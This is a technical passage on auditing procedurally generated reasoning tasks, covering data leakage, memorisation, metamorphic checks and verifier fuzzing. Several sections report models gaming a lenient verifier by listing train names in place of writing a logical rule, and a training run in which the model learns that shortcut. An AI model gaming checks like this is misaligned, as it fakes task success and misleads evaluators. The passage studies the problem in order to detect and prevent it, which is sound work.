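The small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell from 72.8% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level to 41.3% at the highest, which suggests that the difficulty settings work on average. To tell whether the 41.3% reflects reasoning, a developer would need to know what guessing would score on each task. An accuracy of 41.3% would be impressive if the answers were large whole numbers, but worse than guessing if they were yes or no.

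### Costs and remaining shortcuts

The simplest baselines take almost no effort to build. A constant solver needs only a list of reference answers, and a random solver is a few lines of code. Partial-input tests and surface classifiers need some training, but the models can be small. Fixing the problems these baselines expose is usually more work.

Balancing one cue in the logic problems required generating 5.6 million examples, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor, ten times as long as generating an unbalanced set. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rules, which covered 90% of the problems. They estimate that balancing up to 110 rules would have required about 56 million examples and 200 hours. A task that runs a slow solver on every draw would take even longer.

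Discarding instances can also change the task unintentionally. If Zhang and colleagues had only dropped problems with surplus answers, they would have kept 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules. This would have balanced the answers but removed most of the large problems. They avoided this by preserving the mix of sizes, which accounts for much of the extra generation.

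Balanced training data can be a poor match for the model's eventual use. If deadlocks are rare in real systems, a model trained on equal numbers of yes and no answers may report too many deadlocks. Developers can train on balanced instances and separately test the model on a realistic mix.

No set of baselines can show that a task is free of shortcuts, because each baseline tests only for the kind of shortcut its developer thought of. Baselines can also miss a shortcut that is rare. If a cue reveals the answer in 2% of instances of a balanced yes-or-no task, using it raises a solver's score by only one percentage point, well within the margin of error for 1,000 instances. Training can still reinforce the use of that cue whenever it appears.

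Testing the trained model on incomplete instances can reveal some of the shortcuts that the first audit missed. For example, a developer can remove the clues from a logic puzzle and leave only the question and the answer options. If the model still scores well above chance, the remaining text contains information that points to the answer.

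## Separating training and test instances

A model that has seen a test instance may answer it from memory, so a high score on that instance is weak evidence of reasoning. Developers usually try to avoid this by generating the training and test sets from different seeds, but two seeds can produce the same instance.

### Why a new seed is not enough

Reasoning Gym's prime factorisation task has only 999 possible questions, so two unrelated draws can both produce 360, however good the random number generator is. This contradicts the statement by Stojanovski and colleagues that no two instances are identical. Sileo and colleagues are more careful about Reasoning Core, writing only that most of its generators can produce effectively unlimited variations.

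Two datasets can also share seeds without the developer noticing. Each example's seed is the dataset's seed plus the example's position in the list, according to Verifiers' *ReasoningGymEnv*, the documentation of a tool for using Reasoning Gym tasks in training. If so, 50,000 training instances from seed 42 use seeds 42 to 50,041, and 1,000 test instances from seed 43 use seeds 43 to 1,042. With the same settings, every test instance would then be in the training set. The tool avoids this mistake by building one dataset and splitting it into training and evaluation examples.

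A safer method is to scramble the seed and the position together. *Parallel Random Number Generation*, a guide from the Python numerical library NumPy, describes a function that does this, so that neighbouring seeds give unrelated streams of random numbers. It puts the chance that a million streams include an identical pair at about 2⁻⁸⁸. But separate streams can still produce the same problems if there are few to draw from, such as fewer than a thousand numbers to factorise.

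### How many test instances repeat

Suppose a generator has M equally likely instances. A given test instance is missing from the training set with probability (1 − 1/M)^n_train, so the expected number of test instances that the model has already seen is

n_test × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^n_train)

The table gives the result for 50,000 training instances and 1,000 test instances.

| Task | M | Test instances already seen |
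|---|---|---|
| Factorise a number from 2 to 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Add two whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 10,000 | 993 |
| Add three | 1,000,000 | 49 |
| Add four | 100,000,000 | 0.5 |

The risk that a test instance repeats a training instance can depend on a task's difficulty setting. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, estimate that their generator can produce about 10²⁴ knights-and-knaves puzzles with eight islanders, so a chance repeat is practically impossible. With two islanders, they had so few puzzles that they used only 200 for training instead of their usual 1,000.

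A large M does not keep the overlap small if the generator favours some instances. If a generator has a million instances but half of its draws come from the same 10,000, the expected overlap rises from about 49 test instances to about 471. A quick check is to draw a sample and count the pairs of identical instances. If all instances are equally likely, n draws give about n²/(2M) such pairs, so 10,000 draws from a million instances should give about 50. A much higher count means that the generator has fewer instances than its developer thought, or draws them unevenly.

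### New puzzles with old solutions

A test puzzle that never appears in training can still have the same solution as a training puzzle. A 4 × 4 Sudoku has only 288 completed grids, because the top-left box can be filled in 24 ways and the rest of the grid can then be completed in 12. A generator that hides eight of the 16 cells can choose them in 12,870 ways, so those 288 grids give about 3.7 million combinations of grid and hidden cells.

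With 50,000 training puzzles in 4 × 4 Sudoku, a test puzzle has only about a 1.3% chance of being an exact repeat. But each of the 288 possible completed grids is the solution to about 174 training puzzles on average. A model could memorise all 288 grids and look for one that fits the clues. It would then score well on new 4 × 4 puzzles without learning anything that helps with a 9 × 9 grid.

Many of the 288 grids are also equivalent to one another. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 throughout a valid grid gives another valid grid, as does swapping the top two rows or reflecting the grid across its diagonal. There are 3,072 combinations of such changes, and only two grids are different if we count grids related by these changes as the same. A developer who wanted the test solutions to be new in this stricter sense would have only one grid for training and one for testing, so the practical solution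 is to use larger grids.

Larger grids help less if the generator can produce only a small fraction of the valid ones. The Sudoku generator from Zeng and colleagues makes every solution by rearranging one standard solved grid with symmetry moves. On a 9 × 9 board, these moves can reach at most about 1.2 trillion grids, which is enough to prevent chance repeats but less than a billionth of all valid grids.

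### Four levels of separation

Developers can separate the two sets in four increasingly demanding ways.

| Separation | What a high test score supports | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | The model can handle fresh draws | Repeats and disguised copies | Almost none |
| No duplicates after reduction to a standard form | It can solve instances it has not seen in an equivalent form | Methods that work only at the trained settings | Writing and running the reduction |
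| Unseen parameter regions | Its method extends to other sizes or structures | Shortcuts that work at every setting | Part of the range is unavailable for training |
| Unseen generators | Its skill carries over to other tasks | Close relatives among the training tasks | Whole tasks are unavailable for training |

None of the first three can expose a loophole in the verifier, because the training and test instances use the same verifier. Copying the target works just as well on unseen Countdown instances, and any non-empty answer to `game_of_life_halting` still passes. Answers that are predictable in the training instances are also predictable in the test instances.

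### Finding disguised duplicates

To remove disguised duplicates, a program rewrites every instance in a standard form and compares the results. For addition, it can sort the numbers, so that 7 + 52 + 30 and 30 + 7 + 52 become the same question. In the three-number task, this raises the expected overlap from 49 test instances to about 256.

Puzzles with interchangeable objects take more work to standardize. For knights and knaves, a program can write out the puzzle with the islanders in every possible order, sort the statements each time, and keep the alphabetically first version as the standard form. This takes 40,320 versions for eight islanders and about 3.6 million for ten. Trying every symmetry of a 9 × 9 Sudoku isn't feasible, so large puzzles require a cleverer method or a looser standard form.

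Developers also have to decide which differences make two problems distinct. Xiong and colleagues compare the logical settings behind their puzzles and ignore names and the order of listed values, so a renamed puzzle counts as a duplicate. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) removes exact duplicates of the finished problem and its solution, within and between the sets. It separately tests whether a skill carries over when the same reasoning appears in a different story. Both choices are reasonable, but a score on "unseen" problems means something different in each case.

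In the two-number addition task, deleting the test instances that occur in training would leave only about seven of 1,000. With an uneven generator, the remaining instances would also be mostly rare ones, which may be unusually hard. It is better to divide the instances before drawing either set. A program can compute a hash (a scrambled number that is always the same for the same input) from each instance's standard form and reserve the instance for testing if the hash ends in a particular digit. Training then rejects about one draw in ten, but it can run indefinitely without using a reserved instance or storing a list of them.

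### What memorisation looks like

Xie and colleagues measured memorisation by changing puzzles slightly. They fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the answer changed. Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those in their altered form, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

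Scores on the eight-islander training puzzles reached about 50%, but the models had also learned something general. Their accuracy on unseen puzzles rose during training, and training on puzzles with one number of islanders usually helped with puzzles that had a different number. As training continued, Llama memorised more puzzles in total, but among the training puzzles it solved, the share it got wrong after the puzzle was changed fell. A model that shows evidence of memorisation may therefore also have learned something more general.

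A model that fails an altered puzzle hasn't necessarily memorized the original. Accuracy was close to zero when Xie and colleagues swapped the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. They suggest that the models may associate knights with honesty.

This training was supervised, and the models saw the right answers repeatedly, up to 50 times in Llama's case. In RLVR a model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it, so memorisation is probably slower. However, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a released language model, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the model's developers reported a score. For puzzles of size 4 × 4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. Puzzles that large are very unlikely to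 match by chance, so the training data presumably reused the published ones.

Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes the increase to the copies. That is plausible, but there was no comparison run without them, and the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies. A model that had memorized every copied puzzle would have scored at least 49.5%, so Olmo must have failed on at least a third of them.

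### How many instances a model needs

The classic experiment on this question comes from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels per game, with the same amount of play each time, and tested them on unseen levels. When the training set was small, agents in almost every game did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

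In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and restarted from the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This would not have been apparent from a rising training score.

The same experimental design works for language models, although the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to them because they start with far more relevant knowledge than an agent that has never seen a game. A developer can train separate copies of the same model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 distinct puzzles, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and see how many puzzles it takes for accuracy on new puzzles to match accuracy on the training puzzles. The repeated training takes a lot of compute. Each Procgen run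 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), so testing a single training-set size on all 16 games with four random seeds takes about 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Harder settings than in training

The third level of separation keeps some parameter settings out of training. Deveci and colleagues did this with ArgGYM, whose 12 tasks each have 15 levels of increasingly rich structure. They trained their model on 82 of the 144 combinations of task and level in levels 1 to 12, and on nothing from levels 13 to 15. The table shows the percentage of held-out instances the model solved completely.

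| Test instances | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Untrained combinations in levels 1 to 12 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| Levels 13 to 15 | 6.2 | 38.4 |

The gains on combinations left out of training were almost as large as the overall gain, so memorised instances can't explain them. But the evidence comes from one training run, and the left-out combinations were not a random sample. Deveci and colleagues chose the training combinations partly because the model sometimes succeeded on them before training. Most of the improvement came from the six tasks in which the model constructs a change to the argument, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the other six tasks, it rose from 16.4% to 26.6%.

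When accuracy falls at harder settings, it is tempting to conclude that the model memorised its training puzzles, but there are other possible causes:

- Small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 10 steps correctly in 82% of attempts and 50 steps in only 36%, using exactly the same method.
- The answer no longer fits. In ArgGYM's training, an answer that the token limit cut off earned nothing, and harder instances often need longer answers.
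- Guessing works less often. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time with two islanders and 0.4% of the time with eight.
- The harder instances need a step that the model has never performed successfully. In one version of an ArgGYM task about preferences, only one of 2,480 answers earned any reward during training, and the model solved none of the test instances before or after.

Some of the harder instances may also be impossible, as in River Crossing.

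The model's starting skill also matters. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of causes and effects. The questions were of three types: what an observation implies, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if something had been different. Each type had 8,000 training and 8,000 test questions, and no network appeared in both sets. The researchers trained the models on one type and tested them on all three.

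In models with 7 billion parameters or more, RLVR generalised to the other question types better than supervised training on the answers alone. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with RLVR than with supervised training, even on the type of question it had practised. Before training, it tried to work through the calculation but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it gave an answer without showing any working. Lu and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's weak initial reasoning, which more training puzzles would not necessarily fix.

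A developer can separate memorisation from these other causes by testing the model on three sets: puzzles from its training data, new puzzles with the same settings, and new puzzles with harder settings. Memorisation should make accuracy lower on the second set than on the first. If accuracy falls only on the third, one of the other causes is more likely.

### Unseen generators

Zeng and colleagues randomly held out 50 of their 400 environments and drew 50 problems from each. They trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments. The smallest collection contained only multiplication, and the next added division, sorting and a number game. Each increase in the number of training environments raised all four models' accuracy on the held-out environments. A single environment can produce unlimited problems, so this is good evidence that more instances of one task are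 no substitute for a wider range of tasks.

The held-out environments were new to the models, but some closely resembled training environments. `CountdownClose` was in the test set, while `CountdownEqual` was in the largest training collection. `SkyscraperPuzzle` and `SkyscraperSumPuzzle` were split the same way. Random selection makes such pairs likely in a large library, and some of the improvement may come from them. Holding out whole families of related tasks would be a stricter test of general reasoning.

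Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer within and across task categories in Reasoning Gym. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on some tasks in a category, its accuracy on another task in that category rose from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each test set had 50 problems, so the gain in games is fewer than two problems per run. Across categories, training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, but training on algebra slightly lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Some of the gains may reflect better formatting, which carries over to almost any task.

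A developer who holds out generators gives up whatever the model could have learned from them. Zeng and colleagues trained their final models on all 400 environments and measured progress on six outside benchmarks. One model's average score rose by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing its original training with more than three times the computing power. Building new tasks for the test avoids this loss but takes more work. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 contest based on Procgen, for which the organisers created four extra games to evaluate the entries.

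### Keeping test sets private and fresh

Anyone with a public generator and its test seeds can recreate the test set exactly. *TuringSpace* (2026), a benchmark of interactive web puzzles, publishes its three test seeds (36, 43 and 50). Its own training data excludes those seeds and uses a separate pool of assets, the ready-made material used in the puzzles. But another developer who trained on seeds 1 to 1,000 with the test assets would train on the whole benchmark, perhaps without realising it.

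A long random test seed, kept private, makes this kind of accident very unlikely. The developer should also save the instances, because a later version of the generator may produce different ones from the same seed. Sileo and colleagues record the exact samples used in each experiment. Keeping the test private also means that outsiders can't check the questions or reproduce a score until the developer releases the instances.

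Even a private test set becomes less reliable if developers use its scores to make decisions. The untrained model's results on a fixed benchmark of 1,440 instances had influenced Deveci and colleagues' choice of training tasks, so they made a second set of the same size for the main comparison. They did not use this set to train models or select the final one.

Generating new instances takes little compute, but scores from different test sets are harder to compare than scores from the same set. A model that solves half of all instances can score four percentage points higher on one set of 1,000 than on another by chance. Developers who replace a test set therefore need to run the older models on the new one, which can take far more compute than generating it.

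## Checks across equivalent instances

A renamed copy of a test instance can sometimes reveal a loophole in the verifier that fresh instances can't. If a model has found a general rule that explains a puzzle about two trains, the rule should still work after the trains are renamed, and a program can check this without being given the rule.

### Relations that keep the answer and relations that change it

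A metamorphic relation is a known link between the correct answers to two related instances. Software testers use such relations when they can't easily tell whether a single output is right, a technique that *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits to the researcher T. Y. Chen. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, describe the link with a formula equivalent to

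a(T(x)) = φ(a(x))

where x is an instance, T is the change made to it, a(x) is the correct answer and φ is the known effect of the change on that answer.

Some changes to a puzzle leave its answer the same. Suppose there are two islanders, A and B, and A says "At least one of us is a knave." If the question is how many knaves there are, the answer is one, and it stays one if A and B are renamed Mia and Tom.

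Other changes alter the answer predictably. Suppose the shortest route through a network from point 1 to point 4 is 1, 2, 4. If points 2 and 3 swap labels, the answer becomes 1, 3, 4. The effect also depends on the question, because the swap would not change the answer if the question asked for the route's length.

### What has to run again

A developer can use these relations to test the solver, the verifier, a model's output or the model itself.

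| What runs again | Example | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | Print the same two dates in another format | At least one reference answer is wrong |
| Verifier, on a renamed output | Relabel a network and the model's route in the same way | The verdict depends on the labels |
| Verifier, on the unchanged output | Rename the trains but keep the model's rule | The output depends on the names |
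| Model | Rename the islanders and ask again | The model's answer depends on the names or varies by chance |

Only the last check needs another call to the model, which makes it by far the most expensive.

Checking the solver across equivalent instances would catch some defects in released libraries. In Reasoning Gym's `time_intervals` task, the same two moments could get different reference answers when written in different date formats. But a renaming test would miss the fault in `family_relationships`, because the program reverses the same relationships whatever the people's names are. Mirroring the board would also fail to expose the fault in SynLogic's Minesweeper generator, which would miss the same mines.

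Scoring an unchanged output on a renamed instance makes sense only if the output should apply to both versions, as a program or a general rule should. A route lists specific points, so it will usually fail on a network whose points have been renamed, even if the model reasoned well.

### Renaming the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used this kind of re-scoring to detect a shortcut in SLR-Bench, a collection of generated puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the directions.

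In their simplest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the rule states that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to list the answers:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The original verifier runs the model's answer in Prolog, a logic programming language. As *SLR* (2025) defines the task, an answer passes if, together with the description of the trains, it implies that every eastbound train goes east and doesn't imply that any westbound train does. The list passes this test although it explains nothing.

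Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, the method that Helff and colleagues propose, works in four steps:

1. The model answers the original puzzle once.
2. The verifier checks the answer on that puzzle.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name, such as `t1` for `train0`, but leaves properties such as "red" alone.
4. The verifier checks the same answer on the renamed puzzle.

The rule about red cars passes both checks. The list fails the second check because `train0` no longer exists. An answer that passes only the original check counts as a shortcut.

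Some of the shortcuts looked more like rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has `car0_1` or another car from a list of named cars. Each car belongs to a particular train, so this rule is still a list of answers.

Giving the trains new names is safer than shuffling the old ones. With one eastbound and one westbound train, a random shuffle leaves the names in place half the time, so an answer that only lists trains by name still passes. The new names should also be random, because a model could otherwise learn to list both the old and new names, such as `train0` and `t1`.

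### Which models listed the answers

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts at each level for six of the models, and the share of hard puzzles solved under the renamed check.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
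| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The original verifier would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5. GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of the hard puzzles but took a shortcut on another 74%, so it would have scored about 77%, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

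About 92% of the shortcuts occurred on medium and hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing when they can't find a rule, which fits the low rate in GPT-5 and the high rate in the smallest model in its family.

More reasoning effort also led to more shortcuts in GPT-5 mini, from none at low effort to 83 at high effort. But it properly solved about 250 more puzzles, so roughly three-quarters of its extra passes under the original verifier were genuine.

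The paper also concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but its comparison between models doesn't establish this. OLMo-3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter version were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues classify the Ministral models as trained without RLVR, yet *Ministral 3* (2026), their technical report, describes training the reasoning versions with GRPO on mathematics and code. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, which also gave them fewer chances to pass with a list. Helff and colleagues presume the training methods of OpenAI's models.

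OLMo-3.1 32B provides slightly better evidence. It had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, and it took 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model took none.

### Training with the renamed check

To test the cause more directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each, using 64 H100 GPUs for about 48 hours. One copy's reward came from the original check and the other's from the renamed check. The setup was otherwise the same, and they recorded scores from both checks throughout each run.

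With the original check as the reward, the training reward and the score under the renamed check rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the other score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is good evidence that a lenient verifier can teach a model to list answers and that renaming removes the incentive, but it is limited to one kind of puzzle and one model, with one run for each verifier. Deng and colleagues found with programming problems that training runs with identical settings can differ a lot in when the model starts relying on a loophole.

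The renamed check also serves as the oracle reward in this experiment, so a small gap can't rule out shortcuts that both checks accept. For example, a model could write a separate clause for each eastbound train, describing it by its combination of colours and lengths. This would still be a list of trains, but it would pass after any renaming. If the generator keeps the hidden rule, it can expose such answers by labelling new trains and testing the model's rule on them.

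The check adds little compute. During training, the verifier can check the renamed puzzle instead of the original, so it still runs Prolog only once per answer. Measuring the gap takes a second run.

### Forbidding names in the answer

A developer could also fix the train puzzles without renaming anything, by using an answer grammar that allows variables such as `T` and properties such as `red`, but no names of trains or cars. This grammar would reject both the plain list and the disguised one before Prolog ran.

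Renaming and the grammar give different results in a few cases. If a model writes the correct rule about red cars but adds the unnecessary line `eastbound(train0)`, the answer passes the renamed check because the extra line does no harm there, but the grammar rejects it. If the grammar allows all of Prolog's built-in functions, an answer might pick out trains by the spelling of their names without containing any full name. Renaming can catch that, as can a grammar that allows only the puzzle's predicates.

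For these puzzles, a strict grammar looks like the better first defence because it is simple and makes the requirement explicit. The renamed check is then useful for finding gaps in the grammar. Helff and colleagues didn't compare the two, so there is no evidence about which works better in training. A grammar can't forbid names in tasks that need them, such as finding a route or identifying a liar.

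### Asking the model again

When an output applies to only one instance, a developer has to give the model the transformed version and compare the two answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle gives the order of every neighbouring pair and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The equivalent version rewords some clues, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the clues and the list of names.

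Each pair of answers counts toward one of three shares: both right (R), both wrong (D) or exactly one right (U). Average accuracy is R + U/2, and consistency is R + D. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1%, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%.

Changes in both directions can also cancel out, leaving overall accuracy nearly the same. Across all sizes, GPT-5 mini answered exactly one of the two puzzles correctly in 32.9% of pairs, yet it scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the equivalent ones.

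Part of this inconsistency has nothing to do with the wording, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A consistency score therefore needs a control in which the original prompt is sent twice, as Jiang and Zhai did. GPT-4.1's answers matched 96.4% of the time on identical prompts and 87.9% on equivalent ones. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 64.8% and 57.3%, so most of its inconsistency would have appeared without any change to the prompt.

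In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 20 relations from formal logic. For example, they replaced "All birds can fly" with "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Each model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. When prompted to reason step by step, the models gave inconsistent answers on between 20.8% and 29.4% of pairs of original and changed problems. The rate was about 33% for changes of names and symbols, and 16% for changes to the set of premises.

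The number of model calls grows quickly with the number of versions. Zhou and colleagues built 76,298 pairs but ran only 3,091 because of the expense. With six models, four prompt styles and two versions per pair, this still required up to about 148,000 calls, and running every pair would have required up to 3.7 million. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models.

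Some benchmarks score a model on several versions of the same question together. *VAR-MATH* (2025) changes the numbers in a mathematics problem to make up to five variants, and its strict score counts the problem as solved only if the model solves every variant. This also penalises ordinary mistakes. A model that solves each variant 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all five only 59% of the time. The strict score is therefore hard to interpret without the average accuracy.

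### Consistently wrong answers

A model can be consistent without reasoning. In one of Jiang and Zhai's tests, Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 91–98% of pairs with 8 to 32 people, but its accuracy was about 50% because it almost always answered "yes".

Consistency can rise as accuracy falls. When Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads (small components of the model) in Qwen3-8B, consistency rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy on the original puzzles fell from 64.5% to 59.0%.

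A transformation also can't expose a shortcut that it leaves intact. An early version of the line-puzzle generator printed the list of names in the same order as the people stood, so a model could read the answer from the list. A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on those puzzles reached 99.9% consistency and almost perfect accuracy, since rewording the clues didn't change the order of the list. Once the names were in random order, its accuracy was 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the equivalent wording, only about five points above the model before fine-tuning.

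Zhou and colleagues measured how often checks across equivalent instances miss errors. Both answers were wrong but matched in 10% to 29% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. A generator usually has a reference answer for each instance, so developers can count these cases instead of relying on agreement alone.

### When the new version is harder or means something else

Renaming can make a puzzle harder for a model even though the logic stays the same. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced all the names in 360 planning tasks with random strings. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the normal names and 152 with the strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, but it used many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its limit. Conventional planning programs were unaffected, because they don't use the meanings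 of names.

A drop like GPT-5's doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, since a person would also find it easier to plan deliveries with a "truck" than with an "xqzv". The choice of new names also matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested three kinds of replacement and found that dictionary words with misleading meanings were the hardest for models and random strings the easiest. Re-scoring an existing output avoids this problem because the model never sees the new names.

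Some changes accidentally alter the correct answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a premise mentions "my car" and the conclusion is "I own a car". If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows. They avoid most such errors by changing the formal logic first and then translating it into English. In a sample of 360 reported inconsistencies, they found five false alarms. They may have missed others, because people checked only the 54 cases that a language model had flagged.

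Relabelling the points in a generated puzzle can change which route is correct if the task breaks ties between equally short routes alphabetically. Before using the original and relabelled puzzles as a pair, a developer can compute the reference answer for the relabelled one and confirm that it matches the answer predicted from the original.

### Rewarding consistency

Researchers have also used consistency between versions as a training reward. Uscidda and colleagues trained models to answer true-or-false questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Mirroring the image reverses the correct answer, while changing its colours slightly does not. The reward depended only on whether the answers to the two versions matched or differed as they should, so training needed no reference answers.

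They sampled eight answers to each version and paired them to maximize inconsistency. Suppose the two versions should have the same answer, and each gets four "true" and four "false" answers. Random pairing would reward about half of the pairs, but their method pairs every "true" with a "false", so none earns a reward.

On new questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.8% with this reward, compared with 79.6% with a reward based on correct answers. The 76.8% is a strong result given that this reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. For example, a model that always confused left with right would satisfy every relation and get every question wrong. The method probably worked because the models were already usually right.

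The evidence from the object-counting task is weaker. None of the changes used for that task affects the count, so a model that always answered 3 would earn the full consistency reward. The correct counts ranged from 2 to 5, and the accuracy measure gave partial credit for near misses. If the four counts were equally common, always answering 3 would score about 71%. The model trained on consistency scored 68.3%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 68.8%.

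A consistency reward is most useful when reference answers are missing or unreliable. In a longer experiment on all four true-or-false tasks, it outperformed the accuracy reward once 20% of the reference answers were wrong at random. This advantage may not carry over to puzzles, because generators can usually supply reference answers easily and their mistakes tend to follow a pattern.

It is also possible to combine the two rewards. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) uses

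r = r_acc + γ r_con

where r_acc is the reward for accuracy, r_con is the reward for consistency and γ sets its weight. This has the same weakness as a format bonus: when every answer in a group is wrong, training reinforces whichever one agrees best with the other version.

In Jiang and Zhai's training runs, a consistency bonus had no effect. They sampled four answers to each of four versions of a puzzle, and GRPO compared answers only within the group of four for the same version. Every answer was yes or no, so each group had at most two different rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled any change the bonus made to the gap between them.

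They then put all 16 answers in one group so that the bonus could have an effect. The bonus raised consistency by 1.8 percentage points with one random seed and 0.2 with another, which is within the normal variation between seeds. When the answers differed, the majority answer was nearly always right, so rewarding agreement added little to rewarding correctness.

Rewarding correct answers to the different versions was enough for a large gain. On 12 pairs of relation words held out of training, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's consistency from 60.0% to between 81% and 84% across runs, and its accuracy on the original wording from 61.4% to about 88%. Jiang and Zhai didn't train a comparison model on single versions, so the equivalent versions may have contributed little to the gain. Sampling all four versions took 16 answers per puzzle instead of four, and in the first run only 28 of the 600 steps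 produced a learning signal.

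## Fuzzing and adversarial auditing of checkers

Renaming the trains exposed a loophole that models were already using. Developers can also search for loopholes before training starts by giving a checker large numbers of wrong answers and seeing which it accepts.

### Property tests, fuzzing and differential testing

A property test states a rule that a checker's verdicts must always obey, then tries it on many inputs. Every puzzle checker should pass at least these tests:

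| Output | Required result |
|---|---|
| The reference answer | Reward 1 |
| An empty output | Reward 0 |
| A malformed output, such as `2*(3` | Reward 0 |
| A known wrong answer | Reward 0 |
| Anything that makes the checker crash or time out | No reward |

The most useful wrong answers for the fourth test are near misses, which break a single rule. In the Countdown example with 2, 3, 4 and the target 24, `24` reaches the target without using the given numbers, and `2+3*4` uses them correctly but equals 14, so a checker needs to test both the numbers used and the value.

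*Veritas* shows that near misses matter when auditing τ²-bench, where AI agents handle requests from airline and bank customers. On 33 of 146 tasks, the official checker rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near miss, such as a run with a required step left out. It caught an average of only 53% of the near misses on those tasks. On another 23 tasks, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

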